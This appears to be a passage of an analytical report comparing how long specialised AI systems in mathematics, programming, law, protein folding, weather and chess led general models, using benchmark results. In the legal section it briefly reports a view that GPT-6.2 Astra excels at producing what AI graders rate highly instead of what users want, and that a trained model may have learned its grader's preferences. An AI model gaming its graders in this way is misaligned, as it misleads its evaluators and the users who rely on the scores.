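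A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points on the 2025 problems, enough for gold. Willison (2025) notes that both models solved the same five problems. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Gemini worked from the official problem statements, wrote its proofs in ordinary language and kept to the contest's time limit. OpenAI published its result on 19 July, two days before DeepMind. DeepMind had announced the silver-medal result on 25 July 2024, so the specialists' lead lasted just under twelve months.

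That figure is a rough estimate, because the two results come from different problem sets. The difference between 28 and 35 points is one problem, and the 2025 set may have suited the models better.

The formats also differed, in ways that could favour either side. People had translated the problems by hand, so AlphaProof didn't have to interpret the wording, but it did have to write proofs complete enough for a computer to accept. The 2025 models wrote for human graders, who can follow an argument without seeing every small step. These models equalled AlphaProof at solving olympiad problems, but that doesn't show that they could have written the proofs in Lean.

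It is also debatable whether the Gemini model of July 2025 was general. Google had trained it further on theorem proving and given it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some hints on how to approach olympiad questions. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, published on 12 February 2026, refers to "specialized versions" of the model. The upgraded Deep Think that Google released to paying subscribers that day also reached gold level on the 2025 problems. Measured to that release, the specialists' lead would be eighteen and a half months, though solutions to the problems had by then been online for almost seven months.

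The lead may also have been shorter than twelve months. Google DeepMind had tried a Gemini-based natural-language system on the 2024 problems and said the results "showed great promise", but it published no score.

### AlphaCode

In competitive programming, contestants write short programs that must pass hidden tests within limits on time and memory. The website Codeforces runs such contests and gives each participant a rating.

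DeepMind announced AlphaCode, a system specialised for programming contests, in February 2022. It generated up to a million candidate programs for each problem, then chose ten to submit using a selection method its engineers had designed. DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode would have finished near the middle of the field in past Codeforces contests. Its successor, AlphaCode 2, followed in December 2023 and reached the 85th percentile.

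General models were slow to catch up. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, ranks GPT-4o, a general model released in May 2024, at only the 11th percentile in competitive programming. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train models that work through a problem at length before answering. The first of these, o1-preview, reached the 62nd percentile in September 2024, and the full o1 reached the 89th in December.

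By these figures, the original AlphaCode led general models for about two and a half years, and AlphaCode 2 led for about one year. Both estimates are rough, because the percentiles come from different contests and OpenAI's come from simulated ones. But GPT-4o was so far behind that the original AlphaCode's lead must have lasted at least two years.

### o1-ioi and o3

OpenAI also built a programming specialist of its own, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the programming counterpart of the mathematical olympiad. It continued o1's reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and added a hand-built strategy for choosing what to submit. The rules allowed 50 submissions per problem, and each problem had several subtasks that earned points separately. The strategy worked as follows:

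1. The software split each problem into its subtasks, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each.
2. The model wrote further programs to generate random test inputs and to check that they were valid. This produced 256 inputs per subtask.
3. The software ran every candidate on those inputs and grouped the candidates whose outputs all matched. Members of a group would probably pass or fail together, so there was little point in submitting many of them.
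4. It ranked the groups by a learned estimate of quality and by how their members did on the generated tests and the contest's public examples. A group lost points each time the software submitted one of its members.
5. It submitted the best candidate from the best group, taking the subtasks in turn and starting with the hardest.

Engineers set the weights in the ranking by simulating earlier olympiads.

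OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, its next general reasoning model, without this strategy. It had o3 write about 1,000 programs for each whole problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation.

| System | IOI 2024 score, 50 submissions per problem | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | – | 1673 |
| o1-ioi without the strategy | 156 (random choice) | 1807 |
| o1-ioi with the strategy | 213 | 2214 |
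| o3 | 395.64 | 2724 |

The maximum IOI score was 600, and a gold medal required about 360. The strategy added 57 points to o1-ioi's score, but o3 gained far more from better training. With 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi would have scored 362, so it had often written a good program but failed to select it for submission.

Part of the strategy reappeared in o3's reasoning, although OpenAI's engineers had not designed it for o3. When it was hard to tell whether an answer was right, o3 often wrote a second program that was simpler but slower, then compared the two programs' outputs.

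The olympiad took place in September 2024 and OpenAI published o3's score in February 2025, so the specialist's lead lasted about five months. The lead was seven months if measured to April 2025, when the public could first use o3. OpenAI built both systems and ran o3 after the event, but it applied the contest's limit on submissions and checked that the problems were not in o3's training data.

o3 also had much more training than o1-ioi, so the result doesn't show that hand-built strategies are useless. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method of grouping programs and submitting them in rotation. With it, gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI problems. So a good strategy can still raise a weaker model to a level that stronger models reach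 without one.

General models have since done much better than o3 in these contests. Lin and Cheng (2025) report in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached gold-medal level in the main international contest for university students in September 2025. In February 2026 Google reported a Codeforces rating of 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think. Contest results are a weaker measure of performance in everyday software work, for which some product companies post-train their own coding models.

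### Systems built around general models

Two systems from 2026 took the lead through their harness alone, with no extra training of the models inside.

Google's AI co-mathematician is a workspace in which several agents tackle a mathematical problem. One divides up the work, and the others search the literature, write code, attempt proofs and review the results. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, May 2026) reported that the system solved 23 of the 48 problems (48%) on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. This was the highest score of any system up to then. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind most of the co-mathematician's agents, had scored 19%. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, entered the problems itself so that Google's developers never saw them.

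Some of the 29-point gain probably came from extra computation. The co-mathematician had up to 48 hours per problem and no token limit, while Epoch's standard harness caps tokens.

The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 in September 2026. The co-mathematician's lead therefore lasted at most about four months, and another general model may have passed 48% sooner.

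However, the two scores come from different versions of the test. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that Epoch found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, and that in June 2026 it revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. The co-mathematician was tested on the uncorrected version, so some of its right answers may have been marked wrong. The gap of almost 50 points is probably too large for the corrections to explain entirely, but its true size is uncertain.

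Johan Land, an independent researcher, built the other system for ARC-AGI-2, a test of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a harness that collects up to 29 attempts at each puzzle from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. In some attempts the models work from a text version of the grids, in some they work from a picture, and in others they write a program that performs the change.

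GPT-5.2 then reads all the attempts together, including their reasoning, and picks the two most likely answers. The software runs this judging step three times and combines the results. On the hardest puzzles, most attempts tend to share the same mistake, so choosing the most common answer often fails. Comparing the reasoning can identify a correct answer that only one or two attempts found.

Land's system scored 72.9%, and the best general model, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, announced the result on 3 February 2026. Nine days later Google reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6%, which the foundation had also verified.

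The announcement came seven weeks after Land submitted his system on 15 December 2025, so the lead lasted 59 days, not nine, if counted from submission. Development had taken several months before that. Land expected something like this, writing that newer models had already narrowed the gap and that the lasting contribution was the method, which others could apply to stronger models.

Land's system cost $38.99 per puzzle, about twenty times as much as GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, which scored 52.9% for $1.90. Land's system scored 20 points higher, but that lead disappeared within two months.

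### Provers for the Lean language

Specialists have done better at writing proofs in Lean. A general model can often find a proof in ordinary language but fail to write it in a form that Lean accepts. PutnamBench is a set of problems from a contest for university students. According to Logical Intelligence, a company that sells a Lean prover called Aleph, strong general models could solve most of these problems in ordinary language, but until recently developers could turn only a small fraction of those solutions into Lean proofs. A system called Hilbert raised the share to about 70% by combining a general model with a specialised Lean prover.

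The most direct comparison of specialists and general models comes from MathArena, which tested both on 41 theorems from research papers. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* lists these results as of May 2026:

| System | Type | Theorems proved, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Aleph | Lean specialist | 14 |
| Aristotle | Lean specialist | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | General | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 6 |
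| Claude Opus 4.7 | General | 6 |

Aleph proved twice as many theorems as the best general models, but Aristotle, another specialised prover, only matched them. The test had 41 theorems, so each score has a standard error of six or seven percentage points, and Aleph's 17-point lead could be partly luck. The table comes from Aleph's maker, but the company took the figures from MathArena's leaderboard.

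Aleph may also have used more computation than the general models. It had solved all 672 PutnamBench problems by August 2026, and Logical Intelligence reports that it took about six hours and cost $74 per problem on average, with a maximum cost of $1,469. If Aleph used similar resources on MathArena's theorems, a larger budget could explain some of its lead.

A specialist, Axiom Prover, also led the Lean project's public leaderboard for hard problems on 2 September 2026, with 264 solved. But the ranking can't measure how far specialists are ahead in general, because the organiser aimed for problems that were mostly out of reach of the public frontier models at the time. He also dropped most problems that Aristotle could solve with a single query, which puts that specialist at a disadvantage too.

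More recent evidence suggests that general models are catching up here as well. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (October 2026) describes agents that wrote Lean proofs for every theorem in VeriContest, a benchmark about proving that programs are correct. The benchmark's creators had found that frontier models struggled most with writing proofs. When the agents could see Lean's error messages and try again, the median proof took three minutes and cost about a dollar. Even a cheap general model, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on a low-effort setting, proved the fifty hardest theorems.

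Nobody had written Lean proofs of these theorems before, so the models could not have memorised them. But theorems about programs may be easier than theorems from research papers, and no specialised prover took part. MathArena's results from May also predate GPT-6 Astra. The best Lean specialist was therefore still ahead in May 2026, but its lead may have ended since.

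## Can a specialist regain the lead by retraining a newer general model?

A company whose specialised system has fallen behind can take a newer general model with downloadable weights, post-train it on the field's tasks and sell the result. If that worked every time, the company could stay ahead by repeating it with each generation of general models.

The legal software company Harvey has tried this publicly. Since 2024 it has led general models, fallen behind them and trained new models to regain the lead. Most of the evidence comes from Harvey, which builds the main tests, trains the models and sells the product. The companies that helped train the models sell training services, so they also benefit from good results. Outsiders have independently run only some of the tests.

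### Harvey's first lead, 2024 to 2025

In 2024 Harvey had OpenAI train a custom model on case law (past court decisions). According to OpenAI's *Harvey*, the company had first tried light post-training through OpenAI's public service, and then retrieval. Retrieval handled simple questions, but litigators need cases that support a particular argument, and those are harder to search for. OpenAI therefore added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of data to one of its base models, starting with Delaware's case law and then covering the whole United States. That is about a thirty-sixth of the financial text used to train BloombergGPT, but Harvey's model started from a much stronger base.

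Lawyers at ten large firms compared answers from Harvey's custom model with GPT-4's and preferred the custom model's answers 97% of the time. Harvey's chief executive said this was usually because they were longer and more complete. The result is good evidence of a lead over GPT-4, but nobody has published a comparison of the custom model with later general models on the same questions, so we don't know how long the lead lasted.

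The next test allows a better estimate. Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (29 August 2024) describes a set of tasks based on lawyers' time entries, the records they use to bill clients. Each task has its own rubric, which awards points for what a lawyer would need and deducts points for faults such as invented facts. The score is the net total divided by the points available, so an answer scores 70% if it earns 16 of 20 points and loses 2 for faults.

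Harvey's systems scored 74%. General models of that generation, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, scored about 60%, according to Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026). The general models were also bad at citing the documents they relied on, and often invented the quoted text or the page number when Harvey's researchers told them to add citations.

That lead lasted less than a year. On 13 May 2025, Harvey (2025) announced that seven models beat the system it had originally tested. Harvey had measured those models inside its own software, so the result doesn't show that they would have won on their own. But in August 2025, Artificial Lawyer's *GPT-5 Tops Harvey’s BigLaw Bench Eval* (2025) reported scores of 89.22% for GPT-5 and 84.13% for the older o3. These seem to be scores for the models alone, since Harvey later gave about 90% as the score of base models such as GPT-5. The lead may have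 lasted under eight months, because o3 had been on sale since April.

Harvey responded by adding models from Anthropic and Google to a product that had relied on OpenAI's. It argued that no single model was the best for legal work any longer, and that a system for choosing between models would do better. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was excellent at drafting but weak on the rules of hearsay evidence. For the next year, Harvey's specialisation was mostly in its harness.

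### How the retraining works

Harvey resumed training in 2026, using open-weight models and a harder test, the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB). LAB has about 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of law. BigLaw Bench mostly required a single answer, whereas in LAB the model gets a folder of client documents and must produce a finished piece of work, such as a memo or a marked-up contract.

Harvey's first attempt used a model with only 27 billion parameters. Harvey's *Post Training Open Legal Agents with Baseten Research* claims that training brought it into the range of closed frontier models on LAB. In June 2026 the company reported a stronger result with GLM-5.1, a general open-weight model, which it trained with a company called Applied Compute. It followed in August with a model called Tenet. The training loop was much the same for both of these, and Harvey gives the most detail for Tenet:

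1. Harvey prepares a task. It consists of an instruction of around 50 words, in the style of a request from a law firm partner, a set of documents with the important facts scattered among them, and a rubric of about 50 pass-or-fail criteria.
2. The model attempts the task eight times. In each attempt it searches the documents, reads some of them and writes its work to a file. One attempt can take more than 1,000 turns.
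3. A second model, the grader, reads the finished work and marks each criterion.
4. Software converts the marks into a reward. Tenet's reward combined the share of criteria met with the number of underlying legal issues solved, and gave a bonus for a perfect result. It also slightly favoured concise work.
5. The software compares the eight attempts with each other. An attempt with reward *r* gets the value (*r* − *m*) / *d*, where *m* is the average of the eight rewards and *d* is their standard deviation. If the average is 0.80 and the standard deviation 0.05, an attempt with a reward of 0.90 gets +2 and one with 0.75 gets −1.
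6. The training algorithm changes the model's weights to make the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. The updated model then attempts new tasks.

Comparing attempts at the same task matters because tasks differ in difficulty. A mediocre score on a very hard task may still be the best of the eight attempts, and the model should learn from it.

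The loop only works if the grader is reliable. For GLM-5.1, Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* describes a check on more than 2,500 criteria. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict on over 95% of them, and the much cheaper GPT-5 Mini matched that shared verdict more than 97% of the time. Harvey then used GPT-5 Mini as the grader, with four criteria per request to save money.

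Harvey and Applied Compute also improved the harness before training. They limited how much text a tool could return, repaired badly formed tool calls and reminded the model to produce its final document. They also added compaction, in which the model summarises its work when its context window (the amount of text it can handle at once) fills up, then continues from the summary. Previously, about 10% of GLM-5.1's attempts had run out of space in the context window. Most models scored higher with these changes alone, but GLM-5.1 did best after training inside the new harness.

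The training raised GLM-5.1's rubric pass rate, the share of criteria it met, from 0.853 to 0.913, above both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Its all-pass rate, the share of tasks on which it met every criterion, rose from 0.059 to 0.126, which beat GPT-5.5 but not Opus 4.8. On the 180 test tasks, that is an increase from about 11 perfect results to 23.

Much of what the model learned was not specific to law. Harvey attributed 185 newly passed criteria to the model reliably producing its document, 243 to more exact figures and statements, and 70 to fewer invented facts. These total about 500 criteria, compared with a net gain of about 600. In one task, a memo on a proposed acquisition, the untrained model wrote its own program to create the document, and the program crashed. The trained model used the tool provided, and the score rose from 0.061 to 0.803.

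Everyone who works with documents needs these habits, not just lawyers, so developers of general models have good reason to train for them too. A specialist's lead that depends on them is therefore unlikely to last long.

### Why the two measures disagree

A model can meet more criteria than another and still complete fewer tasks, because a task is complete only when all its criteria are met. Suppose two models each do ten tasks with 50 criteria per task. Model A misses two criteria on every task, so it meets 96% of the criteria but completes no tasks. Model B meets every criterion on four tasks and misses ten on each of the other six, so it meets only 88% of the criteria but completes 40% of the tasks.

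The trained GLM-5.1 and Opus 4.8 differ in this way, though less sharply. Each LAB task has around 55 criteria. A model with an independent 91.3% chance of meeting each one would complete fewer than 1% of tasks, but GLM-5.1 completed 12.6%. The criteria it missed must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks, and those Opus 4.8 missed are presumably more concentrated.

The better measure depends on how lawyers use the work. Fireworks, a company that trains and runs models for customers, argues for the all-pass rate, because a report that finds eight of ten risks in a deal is incomplete rather than 80% useful. This argument is convincing for work that goes straight to a client, but a lawyer who checks every draft may care more about the average number of faults.

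The all-pass rate is also more sensitive to grading errors, because one wrong mark can turn a perfect result into a failure. If a grader marks 97% of criteria correctly and its mistakes are random, it will make at least one mistake on about four out of five tasks with 55 criteria. Harvey also used GPT-5 Mini to grade the final test and chose it partly for use in training, so the trained model may have learned some of what that grader tends to reward as well as how to do better legal work.

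Other details of the set-up also have large effects. Fireworks ran the untrained GLM-5.1 in its own harness on a different sample of 100 LAB tasks, and the model completed 12, about the rate it reached after training in Harvey's tests. Because the tasks were different, this doesn't refute Harvey's result, but it shows that all-pass rates from different set-ups are hard to compare.

Fireworks then tried two cheaper ways to improve open-weight models. In the first, it ran Kimi K2.6 on LAB tasks, kept the attempts that met the rubric criteria and trained the same model to imitate them. This raised the model's score from 11 to 15 completed tasks out of 100. The second involved no training and let GLM-5.1 call Claude Opus 4.7 for advice when it was uncertain. GLM-5.1 did this less than once per task on average and completed 18 tasks, compared with 14 for Opus 4.7 alone. With 100 tasks, differences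 this small could easily be chance, but they suggest that a good harness can add about as much as simple retraining.

### Harvey Tenet

According to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*, Harvey introduced Tenet, its first proprietary model, on 20 August 2026, after years of routing customers' work through models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Harvey built Tenet on Kimi K3, an open-weight general model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Harvey and Fireworks trained it on about 1,750 task environments, using about 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months. They trained a much smaller set of added weights that adjusts K3's weights, instead of altering all of K3's weights directly.

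The training appears to have begun before K3 was public. Lambert (2026) reports in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, which was only five weeks before Tenet. Harvey presumably had early access to K3 or counted preparatory work in the two months. A company without early access would have started later and had less time before the next general models arrived.

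Fireworks' *Post Training Kimi K3 with Harvey for Long Horizon Legal Work* gives the main results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Tenet |
|---|---|---|
| LAB, all-pass rate | 10.8% | 19.7% |
| LAB Contracts, all-pass rate | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8% | 74.0% |
| Redline Bench, contract negotiation | 49.3% | 55.5% |

Tenet came second on LAB and first on LAB Contracts, which covers in-house legal work. Its first place is weak evidence of a lead, because Harvey ran all the models itself and LAB Contracts has only 50 held-out tasks, so the two-point gain over K3 amounts to one task.

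The gain on LAB is more convincing, because it was almost nine points on tasks that Harvey had kept out of training. Tenet got perfect results on about 24 of the 120 tasks, compared with about 13 for K3. However, Vals AI, a company that runs independent tests of AI models, tested K3, while Harvey tested Tenet itself, so small differences in set-up may account for part of the gain. Harvey also built the training tasks to the same pattern as LAB, so the LAB score probably overstates how well Tenet would do on legal work in other formats.

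APEX Agents and Redline Bench are useful tests because other companies built them and Tenet had not trained on them. The 15-point gain on APEX Agents overstates the effect of the training, because Harvey ran Tenet in its own harness. K3 without the legal training scored 67.5% in that harness, so the harness accounts for nearly nine points of the gain and the training for between six and seven. On Redline Bench, Harvey used the test maker's standard set-up, and Tenet still gained about six points. Legal training therefore seems to have moderately improved K3's legal work in general.

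Retraining can also damage skills that the new training doesn't exercise, a problem called forgetting. Tenet largely avoided this, and its scores on tests of legal knowledge, such as LegalBench, stayed close to K3's. On the hardest questions in another test of legal and financial reasoning, Tenet scored 36.8% and K3 scored 36.0%, which is no real difference. Tenet's advantage over K3 was in carrying out long assignments.

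Much of Tenet's strength came from its base model. Moonshot's product site Kimi reports that Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, ran K3 on its own version of LAB in a minimal harness. K3, a general model without Harvey's legal training, had the highest all-pass rate in that evaluation at 26.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5 at 14.2%.

### Have general models passed Tenet?

By late October 2026, at least one general model probably had. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) ranks 33 models on LAB's held-out tasks as of 30 October. These are some of its results:

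| General model | Criteria met | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% |
| Muse Spark Open | – | 25.0% |
| Wonder | 96.0% | 23.8% |
| Wonder Full | 96.1% | 23.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 93.7% | 18.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 93.7% | 14.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 93.5% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 9.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 7.1% |

Tenet is not on the list, and its 19.7% comes from a comparison with an earlier version of the leaderboard. Vals AI has since improved the harness, and Harvey has removed 17 criteria that no model could meet. K3's score rose from 10.8% to 12.9% between the two versions. Tenet would now score about 22% if it had gained the same number of points, or about 24% if its score had risen in the same proportion. These estimates may be too high, because one of the changes helps models that stop work without submitting anything, and Tenet's training had probably already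 made that rare.

On this estimate, Gemini 4 Argon is three to five points ahead of Tenet, Muse Spark Open is slightly ahead and the two Wonder models are about level. Each score has a standard error of about four points, so even Argon's advantage isn't certain. Tenet was second on LAB when it appeared, so by the usual definition it never led on that test. If general models overtook it, they did so within ten weeks.

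The earlier GLM-5.1 specialist may have had a similarly short lead. The general GLM 5.3, released on 18 August, met 93.7% of the criteria in Vals AI's test and completed 14.6% of the tasks. The legal version of GLM-5.1 had reached 91.3% and 12.6% in June. The tasks and graders differed, but the next models in the same family seem to have reached roughly the same level without Harvey's training.

Tenet still outperforms some very capable models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both completed fewer tasks than the untrained K3, so a law firm that compared Tenet only with those two would probably have found it well ahead.

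Harvey could now retrain a newer base model, such as Meta's Muse Spark Open, which has downloadable weights. If legal training helped it as much as it helped K3, the result would comfortably lead the October ranking. But open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones, so in most model generations part of the gain from retraining only makes up for the weaker base.

### Narrower jobs and other companies

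Harvey's largest gains came on jobs much narrower than legal work as a whole. One is due diligence, in which lawyers search a company's documents for risks before a client buys it. A single task in Harvey's test can involve 80 million tokens, far more than a model can read at once. No general model or ordinary coding agent met more than 43.8% of the criteria. Harvey put the open-weight model GLM-5.2 into a harness that lets a lead agent search the documents with code and delegate parts of the work to other agents. With this harness, GLM-5.2 scored 46.1% before training and 60.1% after.

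Before training, GLM-5.2 tended to delegate too little and leave documents unread. The trained model's 16-point lead is the largest in Harvey's 2026 results, but Harvey reports results in that harness only for GLM-5.2. A frontier model might also do much better in it, so the lead over general models with the same tools could be smaller.

Harvey trained another version of GLM-5.2 for a product that extracts facts from up to 10,000 documents into a table. It scored 3.6 points higher than the strongest alternatives on answer quality and 12.1 points higher on citation quality, at about a tenth of the cost per cell. The model learned to leave a question unanswered when it didn't apply to a document, and to cite only the passages that supported its answer. These behaviours are particularly suited to this product, so a general model is less likely to acquire them by chance.

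Retraining a third model on one firm's past work made the system cheaper without giving it a clear lead in quality. The model is based on Qwen3.8-27B, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 100 million tokens of invented client files before answering questions about them. It was competitive with frontier models and cost 90% less per query, because it no longer had to search all the files each time.

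Results from outside Harvey are similar. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes a model for finance, law, consulting and business operations, which the company made by retraining the open-weight GLM-5.3 Flash. Retraining raised the model's average score on six tests by 4.1 points. On the company's internal test, Ultramarine beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but was up to three points behind the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, so it had no lead at release even by its maker's account. Its attraction is its price of $0.13 per task, compared with $1.26 for GPT-6 Sol and $6.96 for Opus 5.5.

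The information company Thomson Reuters has also entered the market with Thomson 1.0, which it trained on content from its own legal database. Its main claim is that the training almost eliminated forgetting, the loss of other skills that usually comes with narrow training. The *Thomson Technical Report* also says that the training improved a wide range of skills, including some it had not targeted. If others confirm these results, a company could specialise a model without giving up much of its general ability, and would have less reason to keep a second model for everything else.

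### Field versions from the laboratories

Companies like Harvey also compete with the developers of general models. OpenAI released Astra for Law on 17 September 2026, two weeks after the general model GPT-6 Astra. To make it, OpenAI combined GPT-6 Astra with instructions for legal analysis and an index of US court decisions, statutes and regulations, rather than training a separate model.

The index helps most with legal research. Business Standard's *OpenAI's Astra for Law* reported that, in OpenAI's own test on 200 research questions from Vals AI, Astra for Law passed 54%, while GPT-6 Astra with ordinary web search passed 38.7%. OpenAI later reported a lower score for the same month, about 46% for the September version on Vals AI's benchmark, rising to 53.8% on 16 November.

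On LAB, eleven weeks of improvements to the general model added ten percentage points, while the legal configuration added less than two. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 4.6% of the assignments and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 14.6%. The updated Astra for Law, which uses GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 16.2%. LAB supplies the documents for each assignment, so a legal search index can add little.

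Astra for Law did better on Artificial Analysis's version of LAB, completing 20.8% of assignments while GPT-6.2 Astra completed 15.0%. This version of LAB gives no credit for work with a serious invented claim, and Astra for Law made about half as many such claims as GPT-6.2 Astra. Both sets of scores depend on AI graders. thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, considers GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Some of GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement on LAB could come from this skill.

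A laboratory can update its specialist product sooner than an outside company can. OpenAI could move Astra for Law to GPT-6.2 Astra as soon as the new model was ready, because the instructions and the index work with any model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), which covers the general model's launch on 17 November, already mentions the legal version's higher score. Harvey had to wait for a suitable open-weight model and then spend two months training it.

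Laboratories can also add specialised training directly to their general models. Meta did this with Muse Spark 1.2, an update Willison covered. It greatly increased the training on coding tasks and trained the model together with Meta's own coding harness, Muse Code. Meta released the result as the next version of its general model and said it had kept its strength in other areas. Harvey used the same method for law, but Meta's use of it produced a better general model, which specialised coding systems then have to beat.

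Some specialised versions stay separate for reasons unrelated to performance. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The model found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and an attacker could misuse the same ability. Such a specialist may keep its lead over public general models for as long as its developer withholds that skill from them.

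Harvey can use its own models for jobs such as due diligence, where retraining has helped most, and buy a laboratory's model for the rest. CNA's *OpenAI launches legal-focused AI platform, escalating race for law firm users* lists Harvey among the companies that can build products on Astra for Law.

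## Where are specialised systems still ahead?

The specialised systems that general models overtook in medicine, translation and mathematics mostly read and wrote text, which is also what general models do best. Specialised systems have kept their leads much longer in predicting protein shapes, forecasting the weather, playing chess and making predictions from tables of numbers. In image analysis, general models have recently passed specialised systems on some tests but not others.

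### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, whose main paper came out in 2021, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. Its predictions are often about as accurate as laboratory measurements.

In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested four general chat models on 180 proteins from three test sets. The models had no tools and had to write out the position of one carbon atom for every amino acid. The researchers compared the answers with the measured structures using the TM-score, which is 1 for a perfect match.

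| System | FoldBench | CASP16 | Structures from early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Random chain | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| ESMFold (specialist) | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

At predicting protein structures, the chat models did little better than a chain that follows a random path. Formatting doesn't explain this, because 707 of their 720 answers were readable. ESMFold, a specialised system published in 2023, was far ahead on every set. The comparison did not include AlphaFold. CASP16 is probably the best test of real prediction, because copying the most similar known protein scores only 0.47 there, compared with about 0.84 on the 2025 structures.

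Chat models lack some of the input that folding specialists use. AlphaFold compares a protein with related proteins from other species. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. OpenDDE, a recent specialist, scored 0.87 on CASP16 with such a comparison and 0.37 without it. ESMFold doesn't need the comparison because it learned similar patterns from the protein sequences it was trained on.

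The output is also a poor fit for a text model. SimpleFold, another specialised system, starts with every atom in a random position and moves them all together in 200 small steps until they form a structure. A chat model writes coordinates one after another, and generally can't go back to move the start of the chain if the end doesn't fit.

### Weather

Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in November 2023, and its successor GenCast are among the leading AI weather models. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its own model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based forecasts since February 2025.

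According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey from August 2026, no agent built on a language model matches weather systems such as GraphCast and GenCast at numerical prediction. This judgment is not based on a direct comparison, so the survey gives no estimate of the size of the lead. Weather agents such as SIREN and DORA instead help people respond to a forecast. The survey recommends testing them with the forecast held fixed, so that nobody mistakes a faster response to a storm for a better prediction of it.

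Language models have also added little to forecasts of simpler series of numbers. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers, describes an experiment in which researchers removed or replaced the language model in three well-known forecasting systems built around one. The cut-down versions did better in most comparisons and needed up to a thousand times less computing time. Shuffling the order of the input hardly changed the predictions, although order is central to forecasting. The experiment covered only three systems, but it shows that a language model inside a forecasting system may add nothing to the forecast.

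### Chess and Go

A chess engine such as Stockfish chooses its move by searching. It tries a legal move, then each reply, then each answer to that reply, and scores the positions it reaches. It then works backwards, assuming that each side will pick its best option.

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead ten moves (five for each side) would mean scoring 35¹⁰ positions, or nearly 3 million billion. A chess engine avoids most of that work by dropping a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already examined. If it examines the best moves first, it has to score only about 2 × 35⁵ positions, or roughly 100 million, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. Go engines also search, using a neural network to pick the few moves worth examining.

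A language model without a search program can reason in words about a handful of continuations of a chess game, but not millions. *LLM CHESS* (2025) had reasoning models play the chess engine Dragon 1 at reduced strength. The strongest, OpenAI's o3 on low reasoning effort, reached an Elo rating of about 758, slightly above the average player's.

Under the Elo system, a player rated *D* points below an opponent is expected to score 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)) points per game, with one point for a win and half for a draw. A human master is rated around 2200, so by this formula o3 would score about one point in 4,000 games against one. The best chess engines are far stronger than any human.

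o3's exact rating deserves little weight. The model came out in April 2025, and newer general models may well play better. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) cites a 2023 estimate of about 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is about 1,000 points above o3's rating, although GPT-3.5 Turbo is a much older and generally weaker model. The two estimates come from different set-ups, and the gap suggests that the set-up matters a great deal. Even 1750 is well below master level.

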